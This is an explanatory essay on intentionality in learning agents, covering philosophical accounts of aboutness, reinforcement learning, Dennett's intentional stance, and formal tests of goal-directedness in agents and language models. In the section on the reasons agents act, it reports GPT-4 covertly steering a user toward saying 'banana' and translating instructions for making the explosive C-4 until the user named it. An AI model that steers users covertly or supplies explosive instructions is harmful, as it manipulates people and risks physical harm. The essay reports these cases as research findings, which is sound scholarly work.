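# Intentionality in learning agents: choice, prediction and aboutness

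## Two meanings of intentionality

In philosophy, intentionality, or aboutness, is the capacity of minds to be about things. A memory can be of a particular summer, a fear can be of a particular dog, and a belief can be about something that may or may not be true. In everyday English, "intentional" means "on purpose". Many researchers who build learning machines use the word in roughly this sense of purposeful choice, and say a machine behaves intentionally if it chooses what to do based on the results it expects.

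A short argument seems to connect the two meanings, but it may rely on an ambiguity in the word "expects". If a machine turns left because it expects to find a charger there, it seems to be in a state that is about the charger. If so, engineers who build machines that choose, predict and learn have also built machines with aboutness, and a problem that has occupied philosophers since the 1870s has an engineering solution. But "expects" can mean that the machine stores a number that affects its choice, or that it has something like a thought about the charger, and the conclusion follows only from the second.

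### Intention, intentionality and intensionality

An intention is the state of being set on doing something or bringing something about. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Rekers et al., 2026) adopts Cohen and Levesque's 1990 definition of intention as "choice with commitment". Intending differs from wanting, since people often intend to exercise without wanting to. The commitment shows in what the agent does next. For example, someone who intends to catch the 8.15 train has to work out how to reach the station, turns down plans that would clash with the trip, and keeps checking whether she is on time. The philosopher Michael Bratman described these roles of intention in the 1980s, and much computer science on planning agents builds on his account.

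Aboutness is far more widespread than intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* counts beliefs, hopes, judgments, love and hatred among the states that have it, alongside intentions, which differ from the rest in the part they play in producing action. A belief that it rained yesterday is about yesterday's weather, which makes it true or false. The belief contains no aim, as nobody can change whether it rained and the believer may not care. An intention to buy an umbrella has an aim and is also about something, a purchase that may never happen. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, makes the same point with a person who intends to capture a unicorn. She has a purpose in the ordinary sense, and it is directed at an object even though there are no unicorns. Human intentions are therefore always about something, but this does not settle whether the same is true of everything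 that engineers describe as having a goal.

Beliefs and intentions also differ in what should change when they don't match the world. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in 1957 with a shopping list. A shopper uses the list as an instruction, and a detective who follows him round the store may write an identical list as a record of what he buys. If coffee is on the list but tea is in the bag, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and the detective's is in what she wrote. John Searle later named these two relations "directions of fit". A belief should match the world, while an intention is there to make the world match it. Any account of choice needs both kinds of state, since a prediction should fit what happens and a preference concerns what should happen. Schöner and Tekülve, in *Autonomously learning beliefs is facilitated by a neural dynamic network*, use Searle's distinction to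 define intentionality as the capacity of mental states to be about the world in both directions. Their "intentional agent" is therefore an agent with aboutness, which covers its beliefs as well as the intentions it acts on.

Intensionality, spelled with an s, is a property of descriptions. The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals, so logicians say they have the same extension, but they differ in meaning, or intension. A sentence is intensional when replacing one name for a thing with another name for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. "Hesperus shines" is not intensional, because Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, so if "Hesperus shines" is true, "Phosphorus shines" is too. "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is intensional, because Ava may not know that both names refer to the same planet.

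Since reports of belief behave like this, Roderick Chisholm proposed in 1957 that intensional language could serve as a test for intentional phenomena. The test fails in both directions. Allen repeats an example of W. V. Quine's from a time when astronomers counted nine planets. Nine is necessarily greater than seven, but the number of planets is not, because the solar system could have had fewer. That sentence is intensional, but it doesn't describe anything mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of the opposite failure. Anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary also saw Ajar, whether or not she knew that Ajar was Gary's other name. If seeing a person is a state about that person, then some reports of aboutness are not intensional. A few philosophers save the test by denying that such seeing has aboutness, which seems a large concession. It is safer to treat intensional reports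 as a common symptom of aboutness.

### Brentano's thesis

The modern debate begins with Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), which claims that all mental phenomena, and only they, have intentionality. Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". When we judge, we affirm or deny something, and when we love, we love something. He revived a scholastic phrase for this, the "intentional inexistence" of the object, which has caused confusion ever since because "inexistence" can suggest either that the object exists in the mind or that it need not exist.

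In a 1911 appendix, Brentano contrasted thinking of something with ordinary relations, which require both their terms to exist. If Cleopatra kissed Caesar, then both of them existed. When someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist but the thing need not, so Brentano concluded that thinking of something is perhaps only "quasi-relational". Uriah Kriegel notes in *Brentano*, a PhilPapers guide to the literature, that scholars still dispute whether Brentano had changed his mind or was clarifying his earlier view.

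Both halves of Brentano's thesis have critics. Against the claim that all mental states are about something, they point to pains and low moods, which are far from obviously about anything. Against the claim that only mental states are about something, they point to sentences. The usual reply is that a sentence has only derived intentionality, borrowed from the people who use it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) treats a thermometer's reading similarly, as about temperature only through the thermometer's makers and users. The second claim is the one that matters for machines, because if Brentano was right about it, a robot whose states were about the world, and owed this to no user or designer, would have a mental life of some kind. Philosophers who hope to explain aboutness in physical terms mostly give up this claim and look for simple forms of aboutness in things without minds.

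Whatever becomes of the thesis, three features mark the phenomenon Brentano described:

- The object of the state need not exist, as when Ponce de León searched for the fountain of youth.
- The state presents its object under some aspect, so that Ava can believe something of Venus as Hesperus and fail to believe it of Venus as Phosphorus.
- The state can be in error, as a belief that it rained yesterday is if the day was dry.

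A theory of aboutness has to account for all of these. It also has to explain what determines the object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the question of what makes a thought about horses a thought about horses and not about sheep.

### The decision-based account

The other tradition starts from action. On the decision-based account, an agent is intentional if it selects actions because of the outcomes it predicts and prefers. The claim has three parts:

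- *Choice.* The agent has more than one action open to it and selects among them.
- *Prediction.* The agent has some expectation of what each action would bring about, and the expectation affects the selection.
- *Learning.* The results of acting change the agent's later expectations, and through them its later choices.

The requirement of choice excludes a stone rolling downhill, which has no alternatives. The requirement of prediction excludes a knee-jerk reflex, which happens without any forecast of where the foot will end up. The requirement of learning excludes a machine with a fixed table of forecasts, even though it could choose and predict perfectly well. If those forecasts matched the world, that would be due to whoever wrote the table, and if the world changed, the machine would never correct them.

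Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from the rewards its actions bring, gives all three parts a mathematical form. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a position paper, calls it a good candidate for a complete science of intelligent agents because it treats "the whole problem of a goal-directed agent interacting with an uncertain environment", a reason taken from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook.

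At each step, the agent is in a *state*, meaning its current situation as far as the model describes it. The agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*. The reward is a number, and the word doesn't imply that the agent enjoys it. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The *value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and carries on from there. Distant rewards usually count somewhat less than near ones. Learning means finding a policy with high value.

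### A robot at a junction

Consider a robot that stands at a junction in a corridor. To the left is a charger, which has always been a blue box. To the right is a parcel. The left route reaches the charger with probability 0.9, because something blocks the way on one trip in ten, and it costs 3 units of effort whether or not the robot gets through. A charge is worth 10. The right route always reaches the parcel, which is worth 5, and costs 1. The expected values are:

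Left: 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6

Right: 1.0 × 5 − 1 = 4

So the robot goes left. It gains 7 on nine trips in ten and loses 3 on one in ten, for an average of 6, although no single trip earns exactly 6.

The robot could arrive at this choice in two quite different ways. A *model-free* agent stores values or action tendencies and does not predict the outcomes of its actions when it chooses. The textbook case is Q-learning, which in its simplest form keeps a table with a row for each state, a column for each action, and in each cell an estimate of how much reward that action brings in that state. The agent looks up its row and takes the action with the highest number. After each choice, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, it updates the estimate with a *reward prediction error*, the gap between what the estimate led it to expect and what it got. For a choice that ends after one step,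 the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward received − old estimate)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. In longer tasks, the agent adds to the reward its discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, so the value of a distant goal comes to affect the estimates for early steps.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the robot begins with 0 in both cells of its table. Its first trip left succeeds and yields 7, so the estimate for left rises to 0.7. A second success raises it to 1.33. Over many trips, the estimate for left settles around 6 and the estimate for right settles at 4. A blocked corridor then produces an error of −9 and lowers the estimate for left from 6 to 5.1, but the robot still turns left. Three blocked trips in a row would lower it to about 3.6, and the robot would turn right. If it always chose the action with the higher estimate, it would then keep turning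 right, because it would get no new evidence about the left. Such agents therefore also explore, which means they occasionally try an action that looks worse.

A *model-based* agent predicts the outcomes of possible actions and chooses by comparing them. It relies on a *world model*, an internal model of how the environment changes, including in response to actions. The model-based robot separately stores the 0.9 probability that going left leads to the charger, the trip's penalty of 3 and the charge's value of 10. It calculates the value of going left, 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, when it needs it. If it finds the corridor blocked, it revises the 0.9.

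On an ordinary day both robots turn left, and an observer could not tell them apart. The model-free robot does make a prediction of a sort, but its cell for "left" holds only an estimate of how much reward will follow. The cell would read 6 whether the reward came from a charger, a parcel or a programmer typing numbers. The decision-based account requires predicted outcomes, so on a strict reading the model-free robot does not meet this requirement, however well it learns.

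### The modest form and the strong form

The modest form of the decision-based account only defines purposeful action. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, for example, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) class Q-learning as reactive, put agents that plan by the sensory consequences of their actions in a middle category, and call behaviour intentional when the agent selects actions to reach an intended end state, which may be many steps ahead. On their scheme a thermostat is reactive, and mammals might be intentional. They state that they use these words in precise but narrow senses within a mathematical framework, and they leave open whether beliefs as people experience them could be treated the same way. Ward et al. (2024) similarly define the intention with which an agent acts by its reasons for choosing as it does, and use the definition to infer the intentions of learning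 agents and language models from their behaviour.

We can assess a definition of this kind by how useful it is and how well it fits ordinary judgments about purpose. It is compatible with Brentano's, since someone could fully accept it, agree that the model-based robot goes left on purpose, and still hold that nothing inside the robot is about a charger.

The strong form makes a claim that could be false, namely that choosing by predicted outcomes and learning from the results explains how states come to be about things. This explanation risks circularity because a prediction, as most people understand the word, is already a state about the future. If the explanation relies on predictions in that sense, it assumes the aboutness it is meant to explain.

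Bickhard defends the strong form in *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents* and sees this danger. He argues that any moderately complex agent has to select among several possible interactions with its surroundings, in conditions where no fixed trigger will do. An interaction can also fail, as when a frog flicks its tongue at a fly and misses. The agent therefore needs an indication of what each interaction should lead to and a way to detect whether it did. If the indicated outcome were a condition in the world, such as being near food, the agent would have to represent that condition first, and the explanation would be circular. Bickhard avoids this by making the outcomes internal states of the agent, which it can reach without representing them. In a machine, a pointer from an action to an internal state is enough to indicate the outcome.

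In the robot, the pointer runs from "turn left" to the internal state in which current flows into the battery. Setting up that pointer presupposes that the corridor is the kind of place where turning left leads to that current. In Bickhard's view, this presupposition is the content. It has a truth value because it is true in some surroundings and false in others. When the current fails to flow, the robot itself can register the failure and learn from it.

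This escapes the circle and gives the robot a state that can be wrong, but what that state is about is much less definite. Its content amounts to "this place is such that turning left leads to current", which a bare live cable on the floor would make true just as a charger would. Bickhard concedes that representations of objects, and of abstractions such as numbers, need further elaboration, which he attempts in other work. Beliefs about the past are also difficult for the strong form to explain. A person may believe that it rained yesterday but expect no puddles, because the sun has been out since dawn. Her belief is still about the rain, so it is hard to equate it with expecting puddles and soft ground, as a defender of the strong form might.

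## Reading intentions from choices

Someone watching the robot at the junction sees only which way it turns. People are in much the same position with one another, yet they usually work out what others want and believe well enough to predict their actions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory of mind on this skill. His theory covers aboutness as well as purposeful choice, because it explains what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Most of the formal work that draws on it aims only to define purposeful choice.

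### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes three ways to predict a system's behaviour. An observer can start from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. She can also assume that it will work as its designers meant it to, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. When neither is practical, she can take the intentional stance, which has four steps:

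1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

The robot has been down this corridor many times, so it ought to believe that the charger is on the left and that the way is usually clear. It runs on a battery, so it ought to want a charge more than a parcel. It should therefore turn left. The observer can predict this without knowing whether the robot stores a table of values or a world model.

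Dennett also claims that a system has beliefs and desires if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably in many situations, and that there is nothing more to having them. Their content is whatever the most predictive interpretation assigns to them. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, and for Dennett there is no further question of whether the bear "really" believes it.

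Dennett counts a system as having beliefs and desires only if the strategy yields predictions that could not be made in practice without it. This rules out a stone. An observer could predict that the stone will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to, but she could predict the same thing from physics, so the supposed desire adds nothing. Many machines still meet this standard, and Dennett accepts this because he denies that human beliefs have a deeper kind of aboutness that a robot's lack.

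### What an agent meant to bring about

An observer can use the intentional stance to predict an agent's action, but an action has many effects, and the agent may have aimed at only some of them. When the robot turns left, its battery fills and its wheels scuff the floor. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to separate intended effects from side effects. Suppose a different action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If that action would then be at least as good for the agent, the outcome was the agent's reason for acting, and the agent intended it.

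Going left was worth 6 to the robot and going right was worth 4. Now suppose engineers guarantee a charge on either route:

Left: 10 − 3 = 7

Right: 10 + 5 − 1 = 14

With a charge guaranteed on either route, the robot would switch to the right, where it gets the charge and a parcel for less effort, so it intended the charge. Suppose instead that the floors will be scuffed whichever route it takes. Scuffed floors are worth nothing to the robot, so left is still worth 6 and right is still worth 4, and it would still go left. The scuffing was therefore a side effect, even if the robot was certain it would happen. Lawyers sometimes treat near-certain side effects as intended too and call this indirect intent, but the definition covers only direct intent.

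The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, a diagram of causes and effects with an equation for each variable the agent doesn't choose. One variable is the agent's decision, some are chance events, and some are utilities, which record how well things turn out for the agent. A *setting* is one way for the random background conditions to fall out. The robot has two settings, corridor open and corridor blocked. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ a policy it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set Y for which

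expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ when Y takes the values that π would have given it

and for which no smaller set would do. The definition can hold Y fixed in some settings and not in others, and the collection of settings must also be as small as possible.

For the robot, the left-hand side is 6. On the right-hand side, the robot turns right but still receives a charge whenever turning left would have delivered one. That happens on nine trips in ten, so the total is 0.9 × 10 + 5 − 1 = 13. The earlier figure was 14 because the engineers promised a charge even when the corridor was blocked. The charge passes the test with either figure. A set containing both the charge and the scuffing would also give 13, but the charge alone is enough, so the definition excludes the scuffing. On blocked trips, turning left brings no charge, and the definition rightly doesn't count this failure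 as something the robot meant to cause.

The definition uses sets because agents can have mixed motives. Someone might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, though none of these reasons alone would have persuaded her. She intends all three outcomes, but not the newsletter the charity then sends her. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes in the diagram runs from the decision, through the outcome, to the agent's utility. No such chain runs through the scuffed floor, so the robot doesn't intend to scuff it. The robot does intend to reach the charger, which lies on such a chain as a means to its end.

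This definition depends on the agent's utilities and its own view of what causes what, and outsiders rarely know either. The paper therefore adds a behavioural definition, under which the agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when an observer fixes that outcome in the real environment. The two definitions agree when the agent would choose optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. An observer could then discover that the robot intends the charge without knowing that a charge is worth 10.

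Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to learning agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers later put the coin in front of this agent, it still ran to the end. The coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although nobody could check every combination of outcomes that might have included the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

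They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by changing the prompt. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical attention. In another exchange, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, then stopped if the user suggested a banana and kept hinting if the user suggested an apple.

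In one odd case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives, because it changed its behaviour once the prompt guaranteed that outcome. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it had no such intention. Or the mention of C-4 may have changed how it balanced being helpful against being harmless, in which case it may have had the intention. The behaviour fits both explanations because the added sentence, which was supposed to change only the outcome, also mentioned C-4.

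### Measuring how far a goal explains behaviour

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer for each outcome. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a matter of degree. By this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the function helps predict what the system does.

The calculation starts with a supposed goal and asks how an agent with that goal would behave. Since real agents make mistakes, it uses a range of forecasts, from an agent that always takes the best action to one that chooses at random. For a single decision, the forecasts have the form:

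probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

When β is 0, the forecast is random, and as β rises, it puts more weight on the better actions. The researchers choose the β that fits the behaviour best and compare the forecast with blind guessing:

score = average log probability of the actual choices − log(1 / number of options)

One example is a mouse in a small grid, with cheese placed at random to its left or right. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best forecast has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 forecast. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

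If the robot turns left on every trip, it also scores 0.69. If it explores to the right on one trip in ten, it scores about 0.37. But it gets the same scores for a supposed goal of scuffing the floor, as long as the left route scuffs it more. When nothing at the junction varies, any goal that favours one route over the other predicts the robot's choices equally well. The mouse gives better evidence because its cheese moves, so a mouse that always ran left would score 0 for cheese.

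MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a target without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's choices more random, its score fell towards 0. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, and the score for the true goal fell even though the agent was behaving optimally. A larger target is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. When they let the algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and its choices matched those of an agent whose goal was only those squares.

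The result also depends on which variables the researchers include. At one extreme, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing those actions. The paper therefore treats the score as a measure of how much evidence of goal-directedness a given set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong variables.

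A low score may also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to allow for this by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, full use of its capabilities would produce an 18 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm tower. Its score is 2/3.

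The researchers estimated what a model could achieve by testing it on each part of a task separately, then simulating an agent with exactly the same ability at every part. The tasks used virtual blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings had a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third also required the model to do the building, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace its chosen one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last combined all of these demands. Eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI attempted the tasks in March and April 2025, with 30 random seeds for each task and sets of three, four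 and five blocks.

Most of the models did not make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but both seemed to fall somewhat short on the two measuring tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then started building after taking one. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance but left it well short of what it could do. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rankings matter less than the method.

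Everitt and colleagues interpret the missing measurements as a failure to pursue the goal fully. They also note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that aimed for both tall towers and short answers would also stop measuring early. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't show whether a model pursued that goal half-heartedly or was fully pursuing a compromise between the two.

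Other measures are meant for courts and regulators. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes an "intention quotient" to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system causes harm. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical texts about intent. The test's lowest level of purpose is for systems with "no goal representation", but a system's level is judged by how steadily it keeps to a goal despite ambiguity and attempts to redirect it. Steady behaviour may be good evidence of purpose, but showing that the system represents a goal takes a further argument.

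### Five measures without a supposed goal

The methods so far all start with a candidate outcome or goal. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, do without one and look for statistical traces of intentional action in the record of what an agent did and what was happening around it. They take five features from neuroscientific models of human action and give each a measure from information theory. The first is *conflict level*, which is how uncertain the next action remains once the current events are known:

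H(A | E) = − Σ p(a, e) log₂ p(a | e)

Here A is the next action, E is the events just before it, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. A robot that always turns left has a conflict level of 0. One that turns left on nine trips in ten, whatever is happening, has a conflict level of about 0.47 bits, and one that chooses at random has 1 bit. The authors expect the level to be fairly high in intentional action, because the agent has to choose between live alternatives. They measure the other features as follows:

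- *Cognitive control* is how strongly events pointed away from what the agent did. Suppose the robot turns left on 80% of all trips but on only 40% of trips when a light flashes over the parcel. If it turns left despite the light, the term log₂(0.4/0.8) is −1, which counts as one bit of resistance to distraction.
- *Memory* is how much information the agent's past actions give about its next one. It should be high, because the steps of a plan depend on one another.
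- *Endogeny* requires that no single event tells an observer much about the next action once the previous action is known. If one did, the event might simply have triggered the action.
- *Complexity* is the information that events give about the next action together but not separately. Suppose two lights each come on at random half the time, and the robot turns left only when exactly one is on. Neither light alone helps to predict the turn, but the two together settle it.

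No measure is enough by itself. An agent that rolls a die has a high conflict level, but this doesn't normally make its choice intentional.

The requirement of conflict fits badly with the measure of MacDermott and colleagues. At the robot's junction, if nothing around it varies, its goal-directedness and its conflict level, in bits, always add up to 1. A robot that turns left every time scores 1 for goal-directedness and 0 for conflict. It also scores 0 for memory, because its next turn is already certain and its past turns add no information about it. It seems wrong to count a steady preference for the charger against the robot. The account may do better with longer and more varied behaviour, but nobody has yet tested it, though Pandžić and colleagues predict that model-based agents will score higher than model-free ones on control, memory, endogeny and complexity.

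They also acknowledge that their definitions are largely neutral about the content of goals and plans. In a footnote, they set aside original intentionality, the aboutness a system has by itself rather than from its users or makers, as not very important for an approach that studies agents from the outside. This is reasonable if the aim is to detect purposeful choice, but a robot could do well on all five measures without anyone knowing what its actions were directed at.

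### Many minds behind the same choice

To say what the robot's choice was directed at, an observer needs to know what it believes and wants. Let p be the robot's probability of getting through to the charger and v the worth of a charge, and let q and w be the same quantities for the parcel. The robot turns left when pv − 3 is greater than qw − 1, which means that

pv − qw > 2

The robot's actual figures satisfy this, since 9 − 5 = 4. But a robot that was certain of reaching the charger and valued a charge at only 8 would also turn left. So would one that valued the parcel at 12 but thought it had only an even chance of reaching it, or one that wanted to reach blue boxes and did not care about electricity. Seeing the same choice a thousand times would not help the observer tell these robots apart, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

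Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. In some of their examples, the agent's actions don't affect whether it achieves its supposed goal. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random counts as optimal. The behavior of a stone, which can't move, also counts as optimal, as does that of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes.

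MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that their measure gives 0 for any goal that a system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so in a maze without cheese, every way the mouse could behave is equally directed at cheese. This objection seems weak, because if the score measures evidence, a 0 means that the mouse's behavior in that maze provides no evidence about whether it wants cheese.

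Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. The robot may want a charge, or a charge from this particular charger, or a charge before noon, or only to avoid running flat. We can always add another condition to a goal's description, and the same behaviour may fit both versions. In CliffWorld, the agent's real goal covered several squares, but its behaviour also fitted a narrower goal.

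Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If a mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the observer needs to know how the mouse reasons about its rival, which is also reasoning about the mouse, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. However, a calculation can have a right answer even if it is too hard to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

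Dennett can accept much of this. He allows that two interpretations might predict a system equally well, and he thinks no deeper fact would then make one of them correct. People who think a belief has definite content are likely to see this as a reason to look for aboutness outside behaviour.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer often can't tell what an agent would do if its environment changed, even under assumptions that are generous to the observer. They assume that the agent has a causal world model, always chooses the best action according to that model, and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment it learned in. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and how well things turned out.

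The paper's example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the data, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B works for 60%. Blood pressure also affects the results. The observer wants to know which treatment the system would choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. The paper constructs two world models that match the data perfectly. In one, B would work for 80% of these patients and A for 20%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The system would choose B if it had the first model and A if it had the second, and the observer can't tell from its past behaviour which it has. Across all the models that fit the data, B's advantage over A ranges from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

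The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after a change of this kind. Whenever the condition fails, there are two world models that fit the same behaviour but disagree about that decision. If the agent learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

Some questions about motives cannot be answered from behaviour, even when the environment stays the same. Bellot and colleagues say that a system intends to be fair if, according to its own world model, a person would fare equally well if they belonged to a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with such a system, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that a system meant to be unfair. Harm is a little easier to assess, because an observer can infer limits on how much harm a system expects to do from its behaviour.

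These theorems assume that the observer can see the measure of success the agent is trying to maximise. If the agent is maximising something else, and the observer knows nothing about how it relates to the visible measure, the observer can't infer anything from the agent's behaviour about what it would prefer in a new environment.

### How much interventions settle

Observers don't have to limit themselves to watching. Suppose engineers gradually increase the effort of the left route, which started at 3, and note when the robot switches to the right:

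- With everything else unchanged, the robot switches when the effort reaches 5. At that point left is worth 9 − 5 = 4, the same as right, so pv − qw must be exactly 4.
- The engineers then remove the parcel, so that going right costs 1 and gains nothing. The robot now switches at 10, so pv is 9 and qw was 5.
- Finally, they clear the left corridor permanently and let the robot learn that it is clear. It switches at 11, so v is 10 and p was 0.9.

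The engineers now know how much the robot values a charge and what probability it assigned to reaching one. They could not have learned this just by watching it turn left. Similar tests on the right-hand route would separate q from w.

Theory also supports this approach. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can predict an agent more precisely if it has learned the effects of its decisions in several environments with different experimental changes. In CoinRun, as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level, nobody could tell whether the agent wanted the coin or the end of the level. Moving the coin settled the question. Behaviour can rule out many candidate goals, though Rajcic and Søgaard may be right that it never picks out a single one.

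The engineers can test only the differences they think of. If they never put the charger in a different box, they won't find out whether the robot wants a charge or a blue box, and whatever they test, other goals would have led to the same choices. They also assume that the robot maximises expected value, that effort lowers this value by a fixed amount, and that the robot understands each change as they do. GPT-4's response to the mention of C-4 shows how the last assumption can fail. Ward and colleagues state that their method requires the observer's causal model to match the agent's, but the observer is partly trying to find out how the agent understands its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with an analysis of the agent's internal states.

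A change in behaviour also doesn't show that the robot predicted anything. If the engineers supply a charge on the right-hand route as well, the model-based robot will turn right as soon as it learns of the change. The model-free robot will keep turning left until exploration has raised its estimate of the value of turning right. An observer who came back a week later would find that both robots had adapted. To tell them apart, she would need to see what they did before they had made any new trips, which is the idea behind outcome devaluation.

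## Testing whether an agent acts on predicted outcomes

Psychologists who study animals face the same problem as the observer of the two robots. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food, or because pressing has produced food so often that it has become a habit. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed criteria for telling the two explanations apart. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to the criteria, and Heyes and Dickinson restated and defended them in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995).

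The criteria are about why an animal acts, so they concern purposeful choice. But Heyes and Dickinson use "intentional" in the philosophers' sense, and they conclude that an animal has states with content if it meets the criteria.

### A belief and a desire

Heyes and Dickinson argue that an intentional explanation of an action is justified only if experiments show that a belief and a desire interacted rationally to produce it. The instrumental belief is that the action causes access to some outcome, and the desire is for that outcome. On this explanation, the rat presses the lever because it believes that pressing brings food and because it wants food. It would have no reason to press if it lacked either the belief or the desire.

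The belief and the desire each have a test:

- *Belief.* The experimenter changes the relation between the action and the outcome, so that the action no longer brings the outcome or even prevents it. If the action rests on a belief about that relation, it should die away as the animal learns about the change.
- *Desire.* The experimenter leaves the relation alone and makes the outcome worthless, which is outcome devaluation. If the action rests on a desire for the outcome, it should drop before the animal has had any chance to find out what acting now brings.

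In the belief test, the animal gets many trials because it has to experience the new relation before it can know about it. In the devaluation test it gets none, because a rat that believes pressing brings pellets and no longer wants pellets needs no further experience to stop pressing.

### When approaching food takes it away

On an omission schedule, the experimenter withholds the outcome whenever the animal performs the action. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, built a runway that did something similar to 40 hungry chicks. The chicks were a few days old and had already learned to eat from the food cup in the runway. A mechanism tracked each chick and moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, and for the other half it moved twice as far. If the cup starts at a distance d and the chick walks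 a distance x towards it, the gap between them becomes:

Cup moves half as far: d − x + x/2 = d − x/2

Cup moves twice as far: d − x + 2x = d + x

Chicks in the first group just had to walk further than usual to reach the cup. In the second group, every step towards the cup drove it away, so the chicks could reach it only by walking away from it.

Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the chicks reached it on 99% of trials if the cup alone moved and on 94% if all their visible surroundings moved with it. When the cup moved twice as far as the chick, the figures were 35% and 22%. Hershberger then switched the mechanism off, and every group reached the food on at least 96% of trials, so the chicks could walk well enough and still wanted to eat.

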